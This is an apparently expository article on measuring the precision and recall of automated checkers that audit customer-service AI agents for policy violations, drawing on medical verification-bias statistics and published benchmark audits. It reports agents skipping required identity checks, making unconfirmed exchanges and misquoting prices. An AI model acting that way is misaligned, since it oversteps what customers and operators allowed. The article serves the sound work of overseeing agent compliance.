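Some policies support several answers even after careful reading, and *DRIP-R* consists of such cases. Borkakoty and colleagues had a language model search Amazon's public return policy for ambiguous clauses, and two people checked the results. One clause allows most returns within 30 days if the product is in "original or unused condition" but defines neither term. Another model then wrote return requests that depend on these clauses. In one, a customer wants to return headphones tested for about two hours, a wall adapter used once, and an unused laptop cover. Amazon has already warned this customer about returning too many things.

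The researchers generated 500 requests, narrowed them to 60, and had a model resolve each one three times. They kept the 35 requests on which its answers varied and five on which they didn't, then combined each of the 40 with ten customer personas to get 400 scenarios. Four models handled every scenario, with seven possible outcomes that included a full refund, a refusal and handing the case to a person. All four reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios, and in 13.3% each reached a different one. Individual models were also inconsistent. When the researchers repeated 98 scenarios three times, pairs of runs by the same model agreed between 29% and 70% of the time, depending on the model.

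People found the requests ambiguous too. Annotators read ten of the requests and the policy, without seeing any model's answer, and marked every outcome a service agent might plausibly choose. They marked about four outcomes per request and disagreed about at least one outcome on nine of the ten.

These rates can't show how common ambiguity is in real returns, because the researchers selected for it. They also concern outcomes, and an ambiguous outcome doesn't always mean an ambiguous verdict. If the policy leaves a refund to the agent's discretion, the agent complies whether it grants or refuses the refund, and two experts who would have handled the request differently can both answer "compliant". This is a good reason to ask experts whether the agent broke the rule instead of what they would have done. The verdict is ambiguous only if the policy is supposed to settle the matter and its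 owner hasn't yet decided how.

The waiver may be such a case. Suppose 20 of the checker's 100 flags are waivers, and the shop has five experts label each of them. Of the other 80 flags, 70 are correct and 10 are wrong. The shop can force a majority verdict on the waivers, exclude them, or keep the distribution of labels and count each waiver as a fraction of a violation. The choice has a large effect on precision:

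| Treatment of the waivers | 2 of 5 experts say "violation" | 3 of 5 experts say "violation" |
|---|---|---|
| Force the majority verdict | 70% | 90% |
| Exclude them | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Keep the distribution | 78% | 82% |

With a forced majority, precision jumps by 20 percentage points when one expert changes her mind, although the experts are as divided as before. Excluding the waivers gives a stable figure of 87.5%, but this doesn't account for the checker continuing to flag waivers in use. "Indeterminate" can also become a convenient label for runs that the checker gets wrong, so the shop should decide which runs to exclude before anyone sees the checker's verdicts. Keeping the distribution uses all the labels, but it needs more than two experts per run, and a 40% share of "violation" labels can arise for different reasons.

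Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separate these reasons. They study language models that grade other models' outputs, but their analysis of human labels applies to any automated verdict. They model the distribution of labels on an item as

O = F E θ

θ gives the shares of people who, after careful thought, would accept only "violation", only "compliant", or both. The matrix E contains the probabilities of careless mistakes. The matrix F contains the probabilities that someone who accepts both answers will pick each one when they have to choose.

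Suppose experts label a waiver and nobody makes careless mistakes. If 40% of them accept only "violation" and 60% accept only "compliant", 40% of the labels will be "violation". The share will also be 40% if 30% accept only "violation", 30% accept only "compliant", and 40% accept either but choose "violation" a quarter of the time. In the second case, however, 70% of the experts would consider the checker's flag reasonable, compared with 40% in the first.

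Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't distinguish such cases, even when raters make no careless mistakes, unless there is an option for every set of answers a rater might accept. For a yes-or-no question, adding "maybe" is enough. In their simulations, one label per item with a complete set of options was as useful for choosing an automated judge as three labels per item with an incomplete set.

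They also reanalysed a public dataset of online comments in which "not toxic" and "hard to say" appear as a single answer. If 30% of the people who gave that answer would also have accepted "toxic", the language model that best matches the majority label makes the same decision as people on 55% of comments, while another of the five candidates does so on 84%. Nobody can check the 30% assumption, because the dataset doesn't separate the two answers. A shop that stored "cannot tell" as "compliant" would have the same problem.

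Until the policy's owner rules on waivers, the shop could report the number of waivers, the precision without them, and the precision under each possible ruling. Here, precision would be 87.5% on the 80 flags without waivers, and either 70% or 90% on all 100, depending on the ruling.

### Mistakes in the reference verdict

Experts also make ordinary mistakes, which can look like mistakes by the checker. If a perfect checker flags exactly the 100 violations among the shop's 1,000 runs, but the experts overlook ten of them, its measured precision is 90 / 100 = 90%. If the experts also wrongly label 1% of the 900 compliant runs as violations, its measured recall drops to 90 / 99, or about 91%. Because the checker is already perfect, changing the encoding to improve these figures would make it worse.

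For an imperfect checker, the effect depends on which violations the experts overlook. Suppose the shop's checker really catches 70 of 100 violations, and the experts overlook one violation in ten, whatever the checker's verdict. They miss 7 of the 70 it caught and 3 of the 30 it passed. Measured precision falls from 70% to 63%, and measured recall is still 63 / 90 = 70%. But experts may well miss the same violations as the checker. If they instead overlook 20 of the 30 violations that the checker passed, perhaps because those violations are price switches, measured recall rises to 70 / 80 = 87.5%.

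Published answer keys contain many mistakes. A cleaned-up version of τ-bench's airline tasks keeps only 26 of the original 50, according to its *Benchmark* page from Princeton. Some of the removed tasks had ambiguous descriptions. In others, the answer key contradicted the policy, for instance by requiring the agent to cancel a flight that the policy forbids cancelling.

Such faults can change how models rank. Anthropic corrected a range of problems in the τ²-bench airline tasks, including the treatment of loopholes, and tested three of its models on both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 70.1% on the original tasks to 87.8% on the corrected ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 70% to 77.4%, so the gap between them grew from 0.1 to 10.4 points. Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 63% to 77.9%, about level with Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, since it chose the corrections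 and built the models, but it submitted the fixes to the benchmark's developer, Sierra. It also advises against using the airline section as a reliable measure of policy adherence. Sierra reports that it has incorporated a broad set of fixes from the community.

Having two experts label every run exposes many mistakes if the experts err independently. Suppose each expert overlooks 10% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of compliant runs. In 1,000 runs with 100 violations, they will disagree on about 36 runs, half of them violations, and will both overlook only about one violation. An adjudicator who reads those 36 runs carefully can correct nearly all the mistakes. But if both experts overlook the same ten price switches because neither compares the tool result with the quote, they agree on those runs and the adjudicator never sees them.

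The shop can also ask its experts to re-read the runs on which their verdict differs from the checker's. They would find the ten price switches this way if the checker had flagged them. However, this procedure can only increase agreement with the checker, because it never corrects a mistake that the experts and the checker share. The experts should therefore also re-read a random sample of the runs on which the verdicts matched.

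Statistical models can estimate experts' error rates without an adjudicator. They treat the correct verdict as unknown and search for the base rate of violations and the error rates that best explain the labels. A common procedure first estimates each expert's error rates from the majority verdicts. It then uses those rates to calculate the probability that each run is a violation, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

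Estimating experts' error rates from their labels alone takes more than two labels per run. If "violation" and "compliant" are the only answers, two experts can produce four combinations of labels. The frequencies of these combinations add up to 100%, so only three are independent. But the model has five unknowns, the base rate and two error rates for each expert. With three experts, there are seven independent frequencies and seven unknowns, which is just enough.

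The simplest models of this kind assume that every run has one correct verdict, that experts err independently of each other, and that each expert's error rates are the same for every run. Each assumption can fail in the shop. A waiver may have no correct verdict yet, in which case the model counts the minority's reading as an error. Experts who ignore tool results will all overlook the same price switches. A long conversation also contains more that an expert could overlook than a short one. Guerdan and colleagues' model allows for several reasonable answers and for some items being harder than others, but it assumes that everyone is equally likely to make a mistake on a given item.

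In their simulations, human labellers' mistakes affected which automated judge scored best less than forced choices did, even when the labellers were wrong 30% of the time. The mistakes affected all the candidates' scores in similar ways. They harmed estimates of how common a property was much more. The shop can therefore probably rely more on a comparison of two encodings against the same labels than on the measured precision of either, unless its experts tend to miss the same violations as one of the encodings.

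## Sampling trajectories and estimating the error rates

If each reading takes ten minutes, two experts who each label all 1,000 of the shop's trajectories will need over 330 hours in total. The shop will probably label a sample instead and estimate the four-cell table from it.

Suppose the shop can label 190 trajectories. The simplest design is a random sample in which every trajectory has the same chance of selection. At a base rate of 10%, the sample would contain about 19 violations, and most of the other 171 labels would only confirm that uneventful conversations had no violations. If only 1% of trajectories were violations, 190 labels would turn up about two, and the shop would need 1,900 labels to expect 19.

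Whatever design the shop chooses, it has to sample from everything the agent did, including the long, messy and abandoned conversations. The US Food and Drug Administration warns in its guidance on studies of diagnostic tests that researchers who leave out difficult cases will overestimate how well a test performs in use. A checker would likewise look too good on a sample of only blatant violations and obviously compliant runs.

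### Sampling flagged and passed runs separately

The checker's verdicts require no expert time, so the shop can use them to choose which trajectories the experts read. Reading only the 100 flagged trajectories would measure precision but not recall. If the experts confirm 70 of them, precision is 70%. Recall also depends on how many violations are in the 900 passed trajectories, which could contain none or hundreds. Recall calculated from the flagged trajectories alone will always be 100%, because that sample excludes every violation the checker missed.

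The shop therefore spends its other 90 labels on passed trajectories, drawn at random from the 900. This is stratified sampling, in which researchers divide a population into groups and sample each group at its own rate. The experts find three violations among the 90. Since the sample covers one passed trajectory in ten, each of the three stands for ten, and the estimate is 30 missed violations:

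recall = 70 / (70 + 10 × 3) = 70%

Someone who forgets the weight and simply counts the violations among the labelled runs gets 70 / 73, or 96%.

Medical researchers call this error verification bias, because doctors tend to verify a disease mainly in patients who have tested positive for it. Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, gives an almost identical example. A test that detects 80% of cases appears to detect 98% if doctors verify every positive result and only a tenth of the negative ones. The standard correction, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983, estimates the share of diseased patients separately among the positive and the negative results and scales each share up to its whole group. In the shop's terms:

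recall = v₁n₁ / (v₁n₁ + v₀n₀)

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of flagged and passed trajectories, and v₁ and v₀ are the shares of labelled trajectories in each group that are violations. With n₁ = 100, n₀ = 900, v₁ = 0.7 and v₀ = 3/90, recall is again 70%.

Precision needs no such correction as long as the checker's verdict alone determines which runs the experts read. If the experts read only the flagged runs that also led to a complaint, precision would be biased too. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* makes the same point about doctors who refer patients based partly on other information.

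The correction can be large, as in a study Alonzo describes of 487 hospital patients with chest pain who took a heart stress test. Among the patients whose arteries doctors later examined, the test had detected 43 of 58 cases of coronary disease, or 74%. But doctors had examined 62.5% of the patients with a positive test and only 6.9% of those with a negative one. Correcting for this difference lowers the estimated detection rate to 24%.

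The 24% is also doubtful, because the correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result, the decision to examine someone was unrelated to whether that person was ill. Doctors probably examined the patients with negative results who worried them most. If so, disease was less common among the rest, and the true figure was higher than 24%. A shop that reads passed trajectories only when a customer complains would have the same problem. Random selection avoids it because nothing about a trajectory affects its chance of being read.

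Researchers often overlook this bias. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, a review of 112 studies in major medical journals found it in 54% of them.

Even a properly weighted estimate can be very uncertain when it rests on only three violations. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval for 3 out of 90 runs from about 0.7% to 9.4%. If the true rate were at the upper limit, a sample of 90 would contain three or fewer violations only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the lower limit, the sample would contain three or more only 2.5% of the time. The interval corresponds to between 6 and 85 missed violations among the 900, so recall could be anywhere from 92% down to 45%. These limits are slightly too wide because they ignore that the sample covers a tenth of the group. One more violation in the sample would have lowered the estimated recall from 70% to 64%.

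*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, reaches the conclusion in its title for cases with few false negatives, the medical equivalent of missed violations. The weights remove the bias but also amplify the effect of chance, since each violation the experts happen to find or not find counts ten times.

### Where to spend the labels

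Reading every flagged trajectory is not the best design for measuring recall, because nearly all the uncertainty about recall comes from the passed ones. For a fixed number of labels, the error in recall is smallest if the shop divides them between the groups in proportion to

- flagged: c × n₁ × √(v₁(1 − v₁)) = 30 × 100 × 0.458 ≈ 1,375
- passed: a × n₀ × √(v₀(1 − v₀)) = 70 × 900 × 0.180 ≈ 11,300

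where a is the number of violations the checker catches and c the number it misses. Out of 190 labels, about 21 should go to flagged trajectories and 169 to passed ones. The shop doesn't know these quantities in advance, but it can estimate them from a small pilot sample.

The designs compare as follows for this batch of 1,000 trajectories. The standard error, in percentage points, is roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the true value.

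| Design | Flagged runs read | Passed runs read | Standard error of precision | Standard error of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 19 | about 171 | 9 | 9 |
| All flagged runs, 90 passed runs | 100 | 90 | 0 | 11 |
| Best split for recall | 21 | 169 | 9 | 8 |
| Every run with a write | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

At a base rate of 10%, the simple random sample estimates recall slightly better than the design that includes every flagged run. The extra flagged runs give an exact figure for precision, but only for these 1,000 trajectories. For future runs of the same agent, 70 confirmed flags out of 100 give an interval for precision from 60% to 79%.

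The design in the last row needs only 150 labels and has no sampling error. The confirmation rule applies only to the 150 trajectories with a write, so there is no reason to search the other 850 for missed violations. This depends on having a complete list of the tools that can change the database. If the encoder forgot one, the missed violations would be among the 850 trajectories that nobody reads. Comparing the list with the agent's tools is a better safeguard than sampling from the 850, since finding no violations in a sample of 40 would still leave room for about 60 in that group.

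The shortcut doesn't work for rules that always apply, such as a ban on subjective remarks. For those, the shop has to sample the passed runs.

Selecting runs by whether a rule applies helps most with rules that seldom apply. For example, Huang's telecom rule about ended contracts applied in only 32 of 456 runs. A random sample of 90 runs would include about six of them, while selecting by applicability would allow all 32 to be labeled. It is reasonable to start with an equal share of labels for every rule and add more for the rules whose violations do the most harm. But some rules, perhaps including Huang's rule on checking a customer's data usage, will have no violations to find. The experts could then conclude that the agent rarely breaks the rule, but they would have no evidence about whether the checker would detect a violation.

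An expert who has read a conversation for one rule can judge it for others at little extra cost. The weights then have to reflect every way in which a run could have entered the sample. If the shop draws half of the runs relevant to one rule and, independently, a tenth of those relevant to another, a run relevant to both has a selection chance of

1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.55

and each label on it counts 1 / 0.55 ≈ 1.8 times. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* deals with the medical version of this problem, in which three screening tests together determine which patients get a full examination, and extends the correction by Begg and Greenes to cover it.

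### Repeated runs of one task

All these intervals assume that the trajectories are independent. The FDA's formulas likewise assume that a study doesn't include several samples from one patient, and the FDA recommends consulting its statisticians if it does. Developers who test agents often violate this assumption because they run the same task several times to see how consistent the agent is.

Suppose the 90 passed trajectories are from 30 tasks run three times each, and all three violations come from one task, in which the agent misquotes the same lamp's price every time. The evidence is then closer to one bad task out of 30. The exact interval for 1 in 30 is 0.08% to 17%, and recall could be anywhere between 31% and 99%.

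In less extreme cases, a common approximation gives the number of independent runs that the sample is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of labelled runs, m the number of runs per task and ρ the correlation between the verdicts on two runs of the same task. With n = 90, m = 3 and ρ = 0.5, the 90 labels are worth 45. It is usually better to draw 90 different tasks and label one run of each. If the shop already has labels for repeated runs, it can calculate the interval by drawing whole tasks at random from its sample, many times over, and recording how much recall varies.

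Real customers can produce the same clustering. During a sale, hundreds of them may ask for the same exchange, and the agent may make the same mistake with all of them.

### Re-reading only the disagreements

A shop could try to reduce the number of trajectories its experts must label by having one employee judge every trajectory quickly and asking the experts to review only those where the employee and the checker differ. Medical researchers argued about this procedure, which they called discrepant analysis. Green, Black and Johnson explain that a new test for an infection such as chlamydia may detect cases that the older reference test misses, and researchers who trusted the older test would count these as false alarms. In discrepant analysis, researchers retest such specimens, reclassify those that prove to be infected, and recalculate the new test's accuracy.

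Suppose the employee overlooks 20 of the 100 violations, regardless of the checker's verdict, and makes no other mistakes. She misses 14 of the 70 violations the checker flags and 6 of the 30 it passes. The two disagree on 68 trajectories, and the experts who re-read these find the 14 violations but never see the six:

| | Against the employee's verdicts | After re-reading the disagreements | True value |
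|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 56% | 70% | 70% |
| Recall | 70% | 74% | 70% |

Precision is now correct, but recall, which was correct before, is now too high. If the employee instead overlooks 20 price switches that the checker also passes, the re-reading leaves recall at the inflated 87.5% calculated earlier, because the experts never see those runs.

Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, raises this objection in stronger terms, calling the method biased and unscientific. He was answering the claim that its estimates of specificity, the share of healthy people whom a test clears, are typically less biased than those based on the older test alone. The claim has some support in the shop's example, where re-reading corrects 14 real violations that had been counted as false. But the procedure isn't a general method for measuring recall, and the shop can't tell from the disagreements how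 large the error is.

The FDA advises against reporting accuracy from a table revised in this way. It says an unbiased estimate requires a reliable standard for settling cases and a check of at least some cases on which both sides agreed. In the price-switch example, the checker and the employee both pass 890 trajectories, 20 of which are violations. If the experts re-read a random tenth of the 890, they can expect to find two violations, and weighting each by ten gives an estimate of 20.

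### Two published audits

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, present AgentPex, a checker that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and judge each run against them. They applied it to 424 runs from τ²-bench, with at most two runs per task from each model. To test the part that judges the agent's messages, including whether the agent asked for confirmation, they had people review 13 flags and two passes from telecom runs. The reviewers found no false flags.

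If reviewers find no errors in n verdicts, the highest error rate that is still plausible (at one-sided 95% confidence) is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 13, the limit is 21%, so precision could be as low as 79%. To get the limit below 5%, the reviewers would have needed to find no mistakes in 59 flags. They also saw the reported violation and its score along with the run, which made them more likely to agree with the flag. The 13 flags concern one of seven evaluators in one of three businesses, so they provide little evidence about the others.

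Recall is essentially unknown. By the same formula, even if both passes were correct, up to 78% of the passes could be missed violations.

Sharma and colleagues' main conclusion doesn't depend much on this. AgentPex found procedural violations in 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs that the benchmark had scored as perfect. If a fifth of those 48 runs were actually clean, about two-thirds of the 58 would still contain a violation that the benchmark missed. They also report that o4-mini was the only one of three models to skip a required identity check, which it did seven times. That comparison depends on AgentPex having good recall, since the other models might have skipped the check without AgentPex detecting it.

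Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, reviewed a far larger share of a checker's verdicts. They used OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of 361 desktop computer tasks in which a hand-written script decides whether each agent run succeeded. The script serves as the checker here, and its verdict of "failure" can stand in for "violation", although a failed task is not a breach of policy.

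The team read every run that the scripts had marked as passed and found none that should have failed. Two annotators re-judged the runs that the scripts had marked as failed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, one annotator identified 37 runs that had succeeded and the other identified 35, with 34 runs in common. Many of these runs were marked as failed because the scripts accepted too few solutions. One task asked the agent to name a photo after the mountain it showed, and the script rejected "Mount Huashan.jpg" because its list contained only variants such as "Mount Hua.jpg". Another script looked for a new spreadsheet column in position C, but the instructions didn't specify a position and the agent had used D.

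The scripts marked Claude as successful on 55.9% of tasks, or about 202 of 361. Adding the 34 successes they wrongly marked as failures gives 236, so their false-violation rate was 34 / 236, or about 14%. This figure avoids verification bias because the team read runs the scripts passed as well as runs they failed.

The overlap between the annotators also gives a rough check on how many cases both missed. If they worked independently and made no false identifications, the estimated total is 37 × 35 / 34 ≈ 38, which is also the number that at least one of them found. They may still have missed some of the same cases, because both were researchers in the same field and knew that the scripts had failed every run they reviewed. Where the two disagreed, Cui and colleagues kept the script's verdict. This favours the script, but counting all four disputed runs as successes would only raise its false-violation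 rate to 16%.

Cui and colleagues used the corrected labels to evaluate their verifier, an agent that inspects the computer after a run. Its accuracy was 83.1% against the scripts and 92.9% against the human verdicts. The annotators read every run that the scripts had marked as failed, whether or not the new verifier agreed with the scripts, so the gain isn't a result of discrepant analysis.

### Correcting a reported violation rate

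Once the shop knows its checker's error rates, it can try to correct the violation rates the checker reports. Write p for the true rate, r for recall and f for the false-violation rate. The formula given earlier for the share of flagged runs is then

q = rp + f(1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

Suppose the checker flags 13% of next month's trajectories. With recall r = 70% and false-positive rate f = 3.3%, the corrected violation rate is 14.5%. But based on the sample of 190, recall could be anywhere from 45% to 92%. The corrected rate would be 23% at the lower limit and 11% at the upper. The formula can also give a negative rate. If the checker flags 2% of trajectories, which is less than the 3.3% expected for a perfectly compliant agent, the estimate is −2%.

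Using error rates from a different agent is the more serious problem. The better agent from the earlier ranking example has a true violation rate of 5% and a false-violation rate of 10%, and the checker flags 13% of its runs. With the original agent's error rates, the correction changes 13% to 14.5%, which is further from the truth. With this agent's own false-violation rate, the correction gives (13% − 10%) / (70% − 10%) = 5%.

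Cui and colleagues' results allow a test of this on real agents. According to the scripts, a weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, failed 77.6% of the tasks. The scripts apparently catch every real failure, so r is 100%, and with Claude's f of 14% the corrected failure rate is about 74%. Cui and colleagues scored several verifiers against both the scripts and the human verdicts. Those scores imply a failure rate of 69% to 72% under the human verdicts, depending on which verifier's scores are used. The scripts' false-violation rate was therefore 21% to 27% for this agent, well above the 14% for Claude. Correcting with Claude's rate removed only about half to two-thirds of the error.

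Medical tests vary in a similar way. *Variation in Specificity of HIV Rapid Diagnostic Tests over Place and Time* reports that one pair of rapid tests, when both were used on the same patients, disagreed in 0.6% of patients in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 7.3% in Ethiopia. A shop that switches to a new model or rewrites its agent's instructions should likewise assume that the old error rates no longer hold.

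### Combining many checker verdicts with a few labels

The shop can avoid borrowed error rates by labelling some of the new agent's runs. With prediction-powered inference, it can still make use of the checker's verdicts on all the others. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the method to get valid confidence intervals from a small set of labels and a large set of machine predictions, without any assumption about how good the predictions are. For an average, such as a violation rate, the estimator has two parts, which *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) writes as

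estimate = average prediction on the unlabelled cases + average of (label − prediction) on the labelled cases

Say the new agent has 10,000 unlabelled runs, of which the checker flags 13%, and the experts label another 200 chosen at random. They find 10 violations where the checker flags 26. The estimate is

13% + (10 − 26) / 200 = 13% − 8% = 5%

This is correct even though the checker's false-violation rate has tripled, because the correction comes from the agent's own runs.

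The estimate is also less precise than the one from the experts' labels alone (10 violations in 200), with a standard error of 2.3 percentage points against 1.5. *PPI++* (2023) notes that the original method's intervals can be wider than those from labels alone when the predictions are poor, and adds a parameter λ that controls how much the predictions count. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version that multiplies both predictions in the formula by λ. Setting λ = 0 uses only the labels, and λ = 1 gives the original method. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and with a suitable λ it is at least as precise as the estimate from labels alone.

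The best λ depends on how closely the checker's verdicts track the experts'. It is about 0.25 for the new agent and 0.65 for the original one, whose runs the checker judges better. With 200 labels and 10,000 unlabelled runs, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| | Labels alone | Original method (λ = 1) | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agent | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Original agent | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

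For the original agent, adding the checker's verdicts makes 200 human labels about as informative as 350 labels alone. For the new agent, it makes them about as informative as 235, a small gain from 10,000 verdicts.

The same approach could narrow the interval for recall, but the checker can't supply the predictions. Recall depends on how many of the passed runs contain violations, and the checker predicts "compliant" for every passed run. The shop would need another source of predictions, such as a language model that reads the whole trajectory. It could run this model on all 900 passed runs and use the experts' 90 labels to correct the model's count of violations.

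The labelled runs must be a random sample of the runs the shop wants to describe, and the checker's predictions must not depend on the labels. If someone has adjusted the formulas to fit the 200 labelled runs, the checker will agree with the experts more often on those runs than on the other 10,000, and the correction will be too small.

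## Separating the steps at which a policy's meaning is lost

The shop now knows roughly how many violations its checker misses, but not what to fix. A developer could spend weeks rewriting the formula when the real trouble is that the log doesn't contain the price. Meaning can go missing at four points between the written policy and the verdict, and the confirmation rule can fail at each of them:

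- **No rule.** Part of the policy never becomes a formula. The shop's sentence contains two duties, to list the details of a change and to get a yes. G (write → P confirm) covers only the yes, so it accepts an agent that asks "Shall I exchange the lamp?" without naming the new lamp or its price.
- **Wrong formula.** A formula exists, but its meaning differs from the sentence. A customer agrees to a new delivery address, and the agent then exchanges her lamp without asking. Her earlier yes satisfies the formula.
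- **Missing fact.** The log lacks something the verdict depends on. If the shop saves space by cutting every tool result after 110 characters, the log may show a quote of $12 and a yes, but not the $40 that the customer paid.
- **Misread event.** The fact is in the log, but the event mapping gets it wrong. A customer who writes "yes, that's my postcode" hasn't agreed to an exchange, yet a mapping that searches for "yes" records a confirmation.

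The omitted duty to list details is a missing rule if the shop counts duties, and a wrong formula if it counts sentences. Either way of counting works if the shop chooses it beforehand.

### Four verdicts on every run

The shop can measure the last three losses of meaning on one sample by collecting four verdicts on each run. This design is a proposal, not a published standard, and its numbers are made up.

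- A: Experts read the full trajectory and apply the written policy. This is the reference verdict.
- B: Other experts apply the same policy but see only the log.
- C: People label the atomic propositions by hand from the log, and a program evaluates the formula on their labels.
- D: The checker runs as usual, with its own event mapping.

Each verdict differs from the one before it in one respect, so comparing consecutive verdicts isolates the effect of each change. B is based on the log, a smaller record than the one used for A. In C, the formula replaces the expert's reading of the policy, and in D, the event mapping replaces the human labels.

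Suppose the shop has ruled that a waiver ("don't ask me") counts as consent. Its sample is the 150 runs with a write, of which 100 are violations:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged among the 100 violations | 100 | 85 | 75 | 70 |
| Flagged among the 50 compliant runs | 0 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Total flagged | 100 | 85 | 95 | 100 |

The experts who see only the log account for 15 of the 30 missed violations, all of them misquoted prices. The formula accounts for another 10, in which the customer said yes to some other change, and the event mapping for the last 5, in which it labelled a remark about a postcode as a confirmation. The formula also produces 20 of the 30 false violations by flagging waivers, and the mapping adds the other 10 because it doesn't recognise "go for it" as a yes.

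The verdicts in B have to come from different people, because an expert who has seen the $40 can't judge as if they hadn't. But different people also disagree for reasons unrelated to the log, and the comparison would wrongly count that disagreement as an effect of the log. To measure this disagreement, the shop can have a second panel read the full trajectories of some runs. The disagreement between the two panels on those runs is the gap to expect even with a perfect log.

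Experts who see only the log will sometimes answer "cannot tell", which is correct when a tool result is cut off before the price. These answers can reasonably count as passes, since a checker should flag only what the log establishes, but they should be reported separately. Fifteen confident answers of "compliant" are more worrying than fifteen of "cannot tell", because they mean that the people who rely on the log don't notice it is incomplete.

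The people who label propositions for C, like anyone who labels single facts, should not also give verdicts on the same runs. Balagopalan and colleagues found a gap between assembled and direct verdicts, so some of the extra flags in C could arise even if the formula were perfect.

The labellers also need a written definition of each proposition, because the definition affects which step an error is attributed to. If "confirm" means that the customer agrees to a change the agent has just proposed, a waiver is not a confirmation, and the 20 flagged waivers are errors in the formula. If it means that the customer consents to the change, the labellers will mark waivers as confirmations, and the same 20 cases are errors in the event mapping, even though the checker is identical. The definition is part of the encoding, so the encoder should write it down before labelling starts.

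### Losses that cancel or overlap

The totals in the table show only net changes, so they hide most of the changed verdicts. Replacing the experts' judgment with the formula changes 30 verdicts, removing 10 correct flags and adding 20 wrong ones, but the total rises only from 85 to 95. The event mapping then changes 15 verdicts and raises the total by 5 to 100, the same as the experts' total.

Errors from different steps can also cancel out within a single run. A customer writes "do whatever is needed, as long as it's under $20", and the agent makes a $40 exchange. Experts who see the full trajectory call this a violation because the agent exceeded the customer's limit. Experts who see only the log pass it because the log omits the price. The formula flags the run because there is no confirmation, and it doesn't allow for customers waiving that step. This verdict is correct only because the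 missing price and the missing waiver rule offset each other. If someone changes the formula to accept waivers while the log still omits the price, the checker will miss this violation.

Suppose four of the 70 violations the checker catches are of this kind. The experts who see only the log then flag 81 violations instead of 85, while C and D stay at 75 and 70. The formula still loses 10 violations that were visible in the log, but subtracting the totals gives a loss of 19 from the log and only 6 from the formula, because the formula also flags four runs for the wrong reason.

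The remedy is to record the sequence of verdicts for every run. With V for violation and P for pass, the misquoted prices are VPPP, the borrowed confirmations VVPP, the postcodes VVVP and the $20 waivers VPVV. Counting these sequences shows the gains and losses at each step. B and C need to be collected for every run, because collecting them only for the 60 runs on which the checker and the experts disagree would miss the $20 waivers, which end in agreement.

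The order of the comparisons matters as well, because some violations have more than one cause. The misquoted prices are invisible in the log, but the plain formula wouldn't catch them anyway, since it doesn't compare prices. To see the effect, the shop could have people label the propositions from the full trajectories and evaluate the formula on those labels before moving to the log. Going back to the original numbers, without the $20 waivers, the same 30 missed violations then divide differently:

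| Order of comparison | Log | Formula | Event mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log first (A to D as above) | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Formula first | 0 | 25 | 5 |

Both rows are correct. The 15 in the first row are violations that no formula could catch from this log, provided the experts used everything in it. The 0 in the second row is how many more violations the shop would catch if it added prices to the log but didn't change the formula, because a fuller log helps only if the formula uses the added data. The log-first order seems the better default for deciding what is possible, but a manager who reads "half of our misses come from the log" might pay for better logging alone, which would recover none of those misses.

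The split is also uncertain, so the shop couldn't safely conclude that the log is the bigger problem. If these 30 runs are a random sample of the violations the checker will miss in future, the exact 95% interval is 31% to 69% for the log's share and 17% to 53% for the formula's.

### Policy text without a rule

These comparisons don't work for a sentence that has no formula, so researchers instead measure coverage, the share of a policy's text for which at least one rule exists.

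*Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to turn governance documents into structured rules, with separate fields for who must act, under which conditions and with which exceptions. The documents were parts of the EU AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, the US privacy rule for health data (HIPAA), and Microsoft's standard for responsible AI. To produce reference rules, two people independently marked the passages that contain rules and wrote the rules out, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. The annotators agreed well on which passages contain a rule (kappa 0.83) and less well on what hazard a rule addresses (0.64).

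The model produced a rule for 55% of the reference passages in the AI Act and for 71% to 76% of those in the other documents. A passage counted as covered if any rule cited it, whatever that rule required. When Datla and colleagues compared the contents field by field, mostly using a language model's similarity score between 0 and 1, the averages were only 0.24 to 0.30. Passages without any rule may have lowered these averages, but they can't fully explain them, because in a separate test with GPT-5-mini and an automatic repair step, the similarity of the fields was only 0.39 even though coverage reached 94%. Two people can word the same condition differently, so a low score doesn't prove that a rule is wrong. But the paper also lists dropped qualifiers, mishandled nested exceptions, and rules that blur "may", "should" and "shall", and these failures would change verdicts. If an encoder dropped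 the word "explicit" from the shop's sentence, the sentence would still count as covered.

A rule can also exist without being testable. The model classified 86% of the rules from the health privacy document as having an objective test, but only 33% of those from the AI Act.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, makes a stronger claim about coverage. Its system translates an agent's instructions into Cedar, a language for permission rules that Amazon Web Services released. Mondl and colleagues tested it on MedAgentBench, where agents read and write electronic medical records, using an 88-rule policy from an earlier team that had written guardrails by hand for 23 of the rules. They state that their Cedar rules cover more but give no total. Comments in their rule files refer to 56 points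 in the policy, of which about 17 appear to have a Cedar rule. That would be 30%, against 26% for the handwritten guardrails, but the percentages aren't comparable because one point can contain several of the policy's rules.

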